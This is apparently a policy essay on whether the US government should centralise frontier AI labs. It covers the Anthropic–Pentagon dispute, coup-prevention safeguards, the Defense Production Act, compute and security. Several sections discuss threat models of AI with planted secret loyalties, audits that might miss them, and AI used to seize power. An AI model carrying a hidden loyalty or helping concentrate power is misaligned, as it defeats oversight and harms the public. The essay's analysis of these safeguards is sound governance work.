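Anthropic was able to refuse the government and keep its two restrictions, which is the best evidence that control without ownership is safer than a takeover. The company took the government to court and won much of its case. The managers of a state-owned Anthropic could hardly have done the same, because the government would have been their employer.

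Other people could also take the company's side. The case records list supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and former heads of the armed services. If AI development had been a single government project, the AI researchers among them would have worked for the government, which was the defendant.

Mistakes may also be easier to correct. The Commerce Department could lift its export controls in a day, whereas a government that had merged three labs would struggle to separate them again.

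But Anthropic's refusal did not necessarily stop the military from doing what it objected to. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns, so he could threaten one lab without losing access to the technology. If the labs had refused together, they would have had much more bargaining power, but the Pentagon would also have had a stronger motive to use the Defense Production Act.

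Refusing can also be very expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It could survive the loss because most of its customers have nothing to do with the military. A smaller lab, or one that depended on government contracts, might have had to give in.

Informal pressure also avoids the checks that a formal takeover would face. To buy a lab, the government would have to find the money and defend the purchase in public, and the owners could challenge the terms in court. A commerce secretary can call a chief executive without holding a vote or publishing a rule. If the company complies, nobody sues, so no judge considers whether the request was lawful. Judge Lin could rule on the Pentagon's conduct because Anthropic refused to comply and because Trump and Hegseth announced their orders on social media. No court has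 similarly reviewed the reported warning about GPT-5.6.

The public may not learn what officials have asked for. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how the news site The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Secrecy makes it easier to abuse pre-release review. Platformer reports fears that the administration could hold back a model it considered too left-wing, or demand favours in return for approval. A voluntary system offers little protection against this if companies believe the government will respond to a refusal with an export order.

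The government could make some of this pressure more formal without taking over the labs. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, suggest using the Defense Production Act's provisions for voluntary agreements and industry surveys. If the attorney general found that no less anticompetitive method would work, the labs could agree on conditions for withholding a dangerous model, with some protection from competition law. Officials would also learn from regular surveys what the labs' unreleased models can do, but the government could keep the answers confidential, so the public would learn much less.

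Soft control probably concentrates power less than a single state project would, as long as a lab can refuse the government and stay in business. Its advantage over a public shareholding approved by Congress is less clear, since the shareholding would at least have published rules. The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters because it makes refusal riskier. If the full court lets the decision stand, a defence secretary could apply the label to any supplier whose terms might limit how the military uses its product, even if the company had acted openly and in good faith. Other labs would then know what could happen to them if they refused, and the Pentagon might seldom need to threaten them explicitly.

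## Can safeguards stop a government project from being used to seize power?

The managers of a single state project could not sue the government as Anthropic did, so the project's supporters need another way to stop a president from misusing it. They propose limits on what the project may do, audits, oversight by Congress and the courts, or shared control with allied countries. Critics doubt that any of these can replace competing labs, and this is the first real disagreement between the two sides.

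### A project that only trains and tests models

Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the safety tests and pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies. These companies would fine-tune the models, which means training them further for particular tasks and teaching them how to behave, and compete to sell them.

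The project would then have no customers to overcharge, and newspapers, opposition parties and state governments could choose among several suppliers. Congress could also limit the project's right to earn money, lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies. These limits would matter most if the project had its own income, but they would do little to restrain a president, who can get television coverage for free.

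The project would still hold the weights, though, and it would have to fine-tune some models itself to test them. Fine-tuning usually needs far less compute than pre-training, so officials who wanted a private version that obeyed only them could probably make one quickly, even though the restriction would make this illegal.

Forethought also proposes requiring any lab that gets far ahead to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The rule would limit the gap in effective compute to about tenfold, but the gap in time would depend on how fast the leader was progressing. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold each year, its competitors would be about a year behind. If AI sped up research so much that effective compute grew tenfold each month,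 they would be only about a month behind, though a month might then matter a great deal.

A state monopoly would have no competitors to buy the weights, so Congress would have to license some companies to hold them and make sure those companies had enough chips, which would partly undo the merger. More copies would also mean more chances for theft, and security is one of the main reasons for having a single project. Someone outside the project would have to check its data centres too, because the project could otherwise evade the rule by training a model in secret.

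In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), who gets access depends on what the model can do:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| **Military research** | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| **Hacking** | At first, only people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring them |
| **AI research** | The project's employees and its auditors |
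| **Strategy** | The public if possible; otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Strategic skill is the AI ability a president could most easily hoard without anyone noticing. A model that plans campaigns, builds alliances and finds legal loopholes better than any human adviser would help its owner gain power without breaking the law.

### Rules and audits

A model spec describes how a model should behave, and developers train the model to follow it. Forethought wants specs to require AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty in a model. It also wants government AI not to serve a political party's interests, and no one person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to military AI would pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials. The project would publish its specs, with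 redactions for military uses, and AI systems would alert outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup.

Rules against using AI to seize power are hard to write. The law is often least clear in crises such as disputed elections, when it matters most. Some steps towards a coup also look harmless on their own. For example, a request to find flaws in military software reads much the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. Forethought therefore wants the project to log how people use its models and review the logs for patterns across many sessions.

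Someone also has to check that the model follows its spec. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code, its change history and other development logs. Building a sophisticated secret loyalty into the model may require unusual code, which an auditor could spot. Different teams would control different stages of training, so that nobody could plant such a loyalty alone.

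The project would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from its weights. Changing even one weight would change the code. If Congress and the courts each kept a copy of the code, they could confirm that officials were using the model the auditors had examined. The fingerprint cannot show whether the model was honest to begin with.

These audits would be least reliable in a single project. Its staff would know far more than any outsider about how to hide or detect a loyalty. If they used AI to run the audit, the auditing system might have the same loyalty. The armed forces and every civilian agency would also depend on one supplier, so a loyalty the auditors missed could spread to all of them. With several labs, one lab's systems could monitor another's.

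### Congress, the courts and inspectors

Forethought would have legislative committees and courts oversee a central project. It also suggests that the legislature might approve the appointment and removal of the project's top officials. The US Senate already confirms senior appointments. Requiring its consent to removals would almost certainly be unconstitutional, because in 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster.

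On 29 June 2026, the Court went much further. It held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal by the president, overruling a 1935 precedent on which dozens of independent agencies had relied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), similar protections at those agencies now appear to be on "precarious legal footing". The Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI agency would lack.

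In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a safety board with legal power to approve or refuse major training runs. Its members would be appointed in the same way as those of two nuclear safety boards, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss any member who voted to refuse a training run, which is a serious problem for the proposal.

Congress could still require a supermajority, such as four votes to approve a training run on a five-member board with at most three members from one party. The president's party would then need at least one vote from outside it. If the president dismissed the members from outside the party and left their seats empty, the board could not approve any training run. This rule would protect the public well from a reckless training run, but it would not force the project to share a model it had already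 trained.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a special inspector general with technical expertise, like the one Congress created to oversee spending in Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand records and report to Congress, but presidents can dismiss them, and Trump removed about 17 in his first week back in office. The Government Accountability Office is safer because it works for Congress and the president cannot fire its head. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts it has the technical expertise, but Congress could pay for that expertise.

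### Sharing control with allies

Forethought's multinational plan relies on the fact that an American president cannot dismiss the Dutch or Japanese government. It borrows its structure from Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents the consortium as an alternative to the usual precedents, the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN. Intelsat began in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave the United States about 61% of the shares. The American share fell as more countries joined, and a permanent agreement took effect in 1973.

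The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founding members 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares, but companies would have none.

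Major decisions would need two-thirds of both the votes and the founders. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, the United States and five of them would have about 61% of the votes, so they would still need support from other members. Four of the smaller founders could block a major decision with less than 8% of the votes.

That protection has a gap. The plan's summary requires the founders' separate agreement, but the draft treaty omits this requirement, perhaps by accident. If companies bought nearly all the shares on sale, and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States alone would have just over two-thirds of the votes.

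Forethought expects a coalition to resist dictatorship because few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. In an invented example, if each of nine leaders independently had a one in ten chance of wanting this, the chance that at least five did would be less than one in a thousand. But the American president would control 52% of the votes, so the argument works only for major decisions. Leaders also influence one another, and authoritarian movements often spread across borders.

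Public opinion is not a fully reliable safeguard either. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%, which is lower but still substantial. Forethought uses the difference as a reason to limit control to democracies.

**Split weights and shutdown switches.** Forethought suggests dividing the encrypted weights among the founders using a method called Shamir's secret sharing. With two keyholders, the secret key is the height at which a sloping line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one other point on the line. They need both points to determine the line and find the key, and one point alone reveals nothing about it. A more complicated curve can require six people, or any other number, to combine their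 points.

This protects stored weights, but someone has to unlock them to run the model. Half the project's compute would be in the United States, where a president could send troops to seize a working copy. The other founders would then have to use their shutdown switches before anyone disconnected the switches. The switches may also conflict with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to cut the data centres off from outside networks, and says this would rule out a remote shutdown device.

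Forethought admits that the United States might not accept the switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its share, which would leave the American chips running.

The members would have to replace the temporary treaty with a permanent one within five years of AGI. The United States accepted a smaller share in Intelsat's permanent agreement, but it needed other countries' ground stations to carry international calls by satellite. If AGI made the United States much less dependent on its allies, it would have less reason to bargain when the five years ended.

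Forethought is more hesitant about an international project than when it first wrote the plan. It now thinks that a sudden intelligence explosion is less likely and that ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

### If a president withholds the best model

Suppose Congress has created a restricted project with all the American safeguards above, and the project finishes a model far better than any other. Citing national security, the president orders the director to keep it from Congress and from the companies that sell the project's models, while White House staff use it for political strategy.

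| Who | How they might find out | What they could do | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The director** | From the order itself | Refuse or resign | The president can appoint someone else |
| **The safety board** | When staff ask to start using the model | Refuse approval if the model is unsafe | The president can probably dismiss them |
| **Engineers** | From their daily work | Complain, leak or resign | Secrecy laws, and no other frontier lab to join |
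| **The inspector general** | From staff or records | Report to Congress | The president can dismiss the inspector |
| **Companies that sell the models** | When no new model arrives | Sue, if the law entitles them to it | Slow courts, and claims that the model is unsafe |
| **Congress** | From inspectors, companies or leaks | Summon officials, cut funding or impeach | A majority loyal to the president |

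The safety board would have little power to prevent a seizure of power. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it to technical safety as far as possible, to avoid concentrating power in the board itself. If the model was technically safe, the board would have no grounds to object to who was using it.

Engineers would be the most likely to raise the alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a formal dissent channel in which a colleague could argue an engineer's case anonymously, but notes that the existing legal protection for people who use such channels is "untested". A government employee who lost their job could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss members of that board too (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

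The companies' best chance would be a law giving them a right to each new model. A court might act quickly, since Judge Lin suspended measures against Anthropic within about a month. But her full ruling took six months, and that would be a long time for one politician to have an AI adviser more capable than anyone else's.

Congress has the strongest remedy because it could cut off the public money the project would depend on. That would stop the next training run, but running the existing model would cost far less, and the president might find that money elsewhere. Congress would also have to overcome a veto to pass a new law against the president's order.

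Allied founders could more easily keep a model from the president than force the president to share it. They could stop supplying chips or shut down data centres. Forethought's treaty also treats deploying a model as a major decision, so four founders could refuse to let the White House use it if their separate agreement were required. But including allies would also weaken the safeguards in one way, because the United States could block a release to everyone else. Any member with more than a third of the votes can stop a major decision.

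Under a better rule, each new model would go to Congress and the licensed companies after a fixed period unless a supermajority voted to delay it. The president could still break this rule, but could not withhold a model just by preventing a vote.

### Whether the rules would last

Forethought mainly objects that these safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A state project would not lose customers to a competitor if it stopped sharing its models. Forethought has also seen no plan that convincingly explains why a project would keep obeying its rules after it became very powerful.

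Forethought also offers the best reply. Some safeguards are hard for one person to remove because other powerful people benefit from them and will defend them. A government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and an ally that holds part of the model weights can refuse to hand them over. Many leaders might also try to take power only if it were easy, so even imperfect rules could prevent many attempts. And politicians who don't know who will be president when AGI arrives have good reason to limit that president's power.

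The example of contracts is a stronger argument for private labs than for a state project. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic change its terms, but a government-owned project would have no separate company to hold the government to a contract. Forethought itself prefers public-private partnerships to nationalisation for a central project.

*Slaughter* shows how legal safeguards can fail. The 1935 ruling that upheld FTC commissioners' protection from being fired at will stood for 91 years, but Trump dismissed two commissioners while it was still the law, and the Supreme Court later ruled in his favour. Competition may not last either, since labs can merge, fall behind or keep their best models to themselves. But a president would find it much harder to end competition among several companies with their own money, staff and chips than to replace a few officials.

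The most durable safeguards keep something the project needs under the control of people the president cannot dismiss. Dutch and Taiwanese companies supply essential equipment and chips, and Congress supplies the money. Even these safeguards would weaken if AI let the project build its own chips or earn its own income, so Congress would have to establish them well before then.

### The same test for the Sanders commission

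Senator Sanders's bill would leave several labs competing, so a president could not withhold the best model by ordering a single director to do so. The president would have to work through the commission that votes the public's half of the shares, or pressure each lab separately.

The commission might not stay independent for long. The bill before the U.S. Senate limits the president's power to dismiss commissioners, but eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection at the FTC. His supporters could argue that voting shares is not an executive power, since private investors do it too. The Court did not fully define executive power, but said that an agency exercises it when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties". A commission would probably be doing that if it used its votes to pursue goals set by Congress, even against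 other shareholders' interests.

A president who could dismiss commissioners could push them to choose cooperative directors at every large lab. The American Action Forum warns that these directors would all have the same agenda and doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordinating rival companies. The directors could justify withholding a model on public safety grounds, and other shareholders could not sue them for pursuing public safety.

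The public might not learn of it from the commission's reports. Its quarterly record of votes would reveal little, because shareholders rarely vote on when to release a model. Its yearly report on what it did in the boardrooms could leave out confidential company information.

Even so, the president would find this much harder than giving an order to a single state project. Managers and directors chosen by other shareholders would know about the decision and could refuse to cooperate. Engineers could leave for another lab, and any lab that released a comparable model would defeat the plan.

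Congress could make the commission harder to capture by requiring five of its seven members to approve any vote or appointment. No party may hold more than four seats, so the largest party could not act alone. If the president dismissed the members from outside that party, the public's shares would go unvoted and control would return to the labs' private owners. That would defeat the fund's purpose, but it would also prevent the president from using the fund to control the labs.

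## Would a government project be faster, safer or more secure than several companies?

Even with good safeguards, a president would have a lot of power over a single AI project, so the project would need large benefits to justify the risk. Supporters expect it to reach AGI sooner than separate companies would, to have more time for safety work, and to keep China from getting its best models. These benefits depend partly on how AI researchers and the Chinese government would react.

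### How much compute a merger would add

In July 2025 Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI development, estimated how large a national project could be. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that the US government would pool private companies' AI chips and spend 0.8% of GDP a year, the share it spent on the Apollo moon programme at its peak. That would be about $244 billion a year today.

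Berg and Ho calculated that by the end of 2027 the project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chips researchers use as a unit for comparing data centres. In 100 days it could train a model using about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. On the existing trend, a training run that large would come about two years later. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho thought the government could secure it, partly by using the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

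Merging the labs accounts for only about half the gain. It would give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest single lab, which Berg and Ho think would bring very large training runs forward by about a year. The rest depends on government help with money, chips and power.

The gain from merging looks similar on more recent figures. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably a little over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The labs inside Google and Meta used perhaps 2.4 million between them. These estimates are tentative, but they add up to nearly 6 million, about three and a half times what OpenAI had. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, so a merged project would have been a little less than a year ahead of OpenAI.

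To get much more compute, the government would have to take chips from other users. Over half of the world's AI compute was outside those five labs, used for tasks such as choosing posts for social media feeds and serving cloud customers.

Public money would also add less than it once would have. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, about 3% of American GDP and nearly four times the share spent on the Apollo programme. Companies can also share chips without merging. For example, Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of its larger successor for up to $15 billion a year.

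Berg and Ho give reasons they might be too optimistic. Engineers usually run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and extra chips may not shorten that sequence much. The government might also start such a project during a war over Taiwan, when new chips would be hard to get.

### What the chips are worth without the staff

Extra chips help less if progress comes mainly from better algorithms. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, though compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

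*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. That is less than a two-thousandth of the number in the run Berg and Ho described, yet some of those models advanced the frontier.

Kaplan's evidence includes three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. After pre-training they were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of ability. The improvement came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. That stage required research to work out how to do it, as well as chips.

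*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. Merging the labs would multiply compute by four or five, but only once. If the merger disrupted research so badly that the project took two years to make one year's progress in algorithms, a separate lab improving at the normal rate would catch up in about 20 months. If the project made no algorithmic progress at all, the lab would catch up in about ten months.

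Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help only a little in small training runs and much more in large ones. So a project with more compute might get more out of the same discoveries, provided the people who made them stayed.

### How coercion could ruin a lab

In the thought experiment *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), J. Hallard, a former employee of a frontier lab, describes how a government could lose those people without meaning to. Hallard imagines what might have happened if the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had escalated, using invented events to show how one problem could lead to the next.

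The government first forces Anthropic to supply an existing model on military terms. Within a few months competitors have better models, so it demands the latest Claude. That model refuses some military requests because of how Anthropic trained it, and after a legal fight the company has to produce a version that won't refuse them.

At first, staff stay but stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long as usual to deliver the new version. Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with safety specialists who object to the work and can afford to resign. Research slows across the company as managers reorganise the teams and replacements learn systems that only their predecessors fully understood.

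Investors now see that the government might take what they have paid for. The company's valuation falls, and it struggles to raise money for the computing power it has already agreed to buy. A collapse would also hurt its suppliers and cloud partners, so the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, and decisions take longer. As the share price falls, employees who joined for the money leave as well, followed by customers. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

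Anthropic has so far fared better than in Hallard's scenario. The government blacklisted it and forced two of its models offline, but investors still supplied about $117 billion in November. This suggests that political risk doesn't deter investors as easily as Hallard supposed. But by then the government had not made Anthropic retrain a model against its will or taken seats on its board, so most of the scenario remains untested.

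The scenario also assumes that one unwilling lab still has competitors. If all the labs joined a project voluntarily, as Aschenbrenner expects, fewer people would leave in protest, and some would stay because they could not do the same work anywhere else in America. But others are rich enough to retire, and strict clearance rules could exclude many of the foreign researchers the labs depend on.

Hallard's own main doubt is that AI may soon replace many of these employees. A lab run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much easier to coerce than one that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers, because governments know how to put pressure on executives. A government might therefore wait until the staff had lost their bargaining power.

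That could happen soon. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, an outside investigation, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably already progressing at least twice as fast as it had before AI contributed much to the work.

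If AI models continue to take on more of the research, a government that seized their weights would also acquire much of the research workforce. That would make a takeover more practical, but it would also add to the worry about concentrated power, because fewer people would be able to refuse an order.

### Whether a merger would leave more time for caution

A merged project would not have to race other American labs. Forethought thinks this advantage is smaller than it appears, because teams inside the project could still compete. Rivalry also gives separate labs some reasons to be careful. They check one another's models, and they publish safety research to appear responsible.

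Regulation or voluntary agreements could also slow the labs without a merger. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that labs disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift compute from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they doubt a year would be enough.

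Faisal reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about AI improving itself. The delay was short, but it shows that a lab can pause without waiting for all its competitors to agree.

A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Forethought agrees with supporters that a larger lead would let the United States be more careful, but warns that the Chinese government might respond by merging its own labs or trying harder to steal American models.

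Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 31 months away.

| Scenario | US reaches AGI in | China reaches AGI in | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No merger** | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| **Merger, no Chinese response** | 20 months | 31 months | 11 months |
| **Merger, weak Chinese response** | 20 months | 29 months | 9 months |
| **Merger, strong Chinese response** | 20 months | 25 months | 5 months |
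| **Strong response, and the merger disrupts American research** | 23 months | 25 months | 2 months |

The merger would increase the United States' lead over China only if it sped up the United States by more months than it sped up China. With a strong Chinese response, the lead would fall from seven months to five. The world would also have less time to prepare, because China would have AGI in 25 months instead of 31.

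Forethought expects more bureaucracy, and perhaps less innovation, to slow a single project down. China might also blockade Taiwan to cut off the project's supply of chips. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, the project's leaders would find it politically difficult to announce a pause, even if they had a comfortable lead.

One reply is that China will make an enormous effort whatever the United States does. *Situational Awareness* predicts a "formidable" Chinese AGI programme even without a war. If China would merge its labs anyway, an American merger would not be the cause, and refusing to merge could leave the United States behind. Forethought also accepts that it could be wrong if China has too little compute to respond effectively.

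### How strongly China could respond

The Chinese government could mobilise its AI companies without nationalising them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes China's approach as "state steering". Officials can require companies to register their models and undergo security reviews, influence which companies get compute, and pair them with state-owned firms. They can also pressure managers through the Communist Party. The government is telling state-owned firms to build more data centres, which gives it more influence over the private labs that use them.

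The Chinese government has good reasons to stop short of seizing a lab. Chinese labs also depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment, so a state-run lab could fall behind even if it got the best chips. Hallard's scenario could happen in China too.

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might intervene more forcefully if a vital company resisted its guidance, if a model caused a serious accident, or if war threatened over Taiwan. It might also do this if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private firms with different priorities. Even then, it would probably begin with stricter licences, guaranteed access to the models and control over who gets chips. This is an outside analyst's interpretation of Chinese policy, but it suggests that merging the American labs could prompt a quick response from Beijing. Chinese analysts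 already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will put national security above a company's values.

China has far less compute to pool. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has only about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as many. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

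Huawei can't close the gap with Nvidia quickly. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that its total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they think American export controls make it unlikely to catch up. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company couldn't make enough chips even for Chinese buyers. China's one clear advantage, according to Yew and Wen (2026) in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, is how quickly it builds power stations, but electricity is of little use to an AI lab without chips.

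AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 12% and predicts that China will combine it into a single national effort. At the end of 2025, 12% would have been between 1.4 and 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or about as much as OpenAI alone had. A merger could therefore help the leading Chinese lab a great deal, but the combined project would still have much less compute than a merged American one.

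Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That supply is vulnerable to American restrictions. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) says that in November Washington and the American labs acted against offshore rental, chip smuggling and the use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. If that is right, the United States has extended its lead without merging any labs.

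However, China may not need to match American compute to produce a very good model. Running at 40% of their top speed, Horinger's chips could carry out 10²⁶ calculations in about five weeks, more than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models. A shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese labs to run experiments and serve customers, but it would not stop them from training a similar model if they learned how Anthropic had done it. So China's fastest response to an American merger would probably be to spy more.

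### Whether one project would keep its secrets better

*America's Superintelligence Project* describes the leading American labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access to them. It favours closer government involvement. With several labs, a spy can choose the one with the weakest security. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to spend on protecting them, and help from government security specialists.

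But a single project would also be a more tempting target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese spies have a 20% chance each year of stealing a model from each of three labs. Their chance of succeeding at least once in a year is about 49%. If the labs merged and the spies tried no harder, it would fall to 20%. If the spies put all their effort into the merged project and raised their chance of success to 50%, the merger would not have reduced the risk of theft, and the stolen model might be better than anything a separate lab could have built.

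Forethought warns that the attacks might also begin sooner, before the project had finished building its defences. A very large project would have many employees and buildings to protect. And if spies already work at the labs, a merger could give them easier access to the other labs' secrets, unless the project kept its teams strictly apart.

Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states from stealing a model than to stop China. Better defences would stop most thieves, but China has the skill and motive to keep trying. Stopping the less capable thieves would still be useful, because a stolen model could help terrorists or criminals even if it made no difference to the race with China.

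The government could get much of the same protection by setting strict security standards for several labs and helping to pay the cost of meeting them. Companies would have a strong financial reason to comply if they could not otherwise sell their models. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this wouldn't work, though it admits it has no special expertise in security. Meeting the standards would still be slow and unpopular with staff, and one careless company could undo much of the protection.

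If a secret project never sold access to its best models, Chinese labs could not copy the models' answers, which would be one further advantage over well-guarded companies. But American businesses, newspapers and opposition parties could not use those models either.

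## What the law allows and what a takeover would cost

A US president can already order an AI lab to serve the government before its other customers. No current law clearly lets a president take over the lab itself, and even if Congress passed one, the government would have to pay the owners.

### What each part of the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed three of the act's seven original titles, or parts, in 1953 and let the other four expire. One of those four was Title II, which gave the government the power to requisition property and came closest to nationalisation.

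| Part of the Act | What it lets the president do | What that could mean for an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Title I** | Put government orders first, compel companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities | Serve the Pentagon first, or give up chips to a government project |
| **Title II** (expired in 1953) | Requisition property | Hand over data centres, in return for payment |
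| **Title III** | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Get public money for data centres or power |
| **Title VII** | Demand information and arrange voluntary agreements between companies | Report on training runs and safety tests |

Some Title I powers are better established than others. Officials regularly use priority orders, including for software. The power to allocate goods is much broader in law, and the government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. But Rozenshtein cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, showing that presidents have barely used it since. Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A frontier lab could easily pay the fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

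Hastings-Woodhouse's plan to claim most of the country's advanced chips for a central project would rely on allocation. To control the general civilian supply of a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

The phrase "national defence" limits the president very little. Congress widened its meaning in 1994, 2003 and 2009 to include emergency preparedness, infrastructure protection and homeland security. In October 2026 the administration announced $42 million of DPA money for a natural gas pipeline to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). A frontier AI lab would almost certainly qualify as national defence if a gas pipeline does.

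Title III can pay companies to expand, but it provides far too little money to buy a lab. The pipeline grant came from a $1 billion fund that Congress approved in 2025. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, all of that money would buy about 2.4% of the company.

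President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called this overreach. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026, which probably relied on Title I, was far more coercive.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them, first to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September. A clause in the next stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended them again to 11 December. The law passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on 2 September.

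In early December 2026 the DPA powers were still in force but due to expire within days. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap, though senators expected one lasting until February or March. A new funding law would extend the DPA only if it included an extension clause like the one in the last law. A long lapse is unlikely, because Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

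The provisions on voluntary agreements are permanent and would survive a lapse, but the power to demand information would expire with the rest. Under Frazier and Rozenshtein's proposal, the labs could therefore still agree on when to withhold a dangerous model, but they could refuse to answer the government's surveys.

House bill H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to September 2031 and change several of its powers. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

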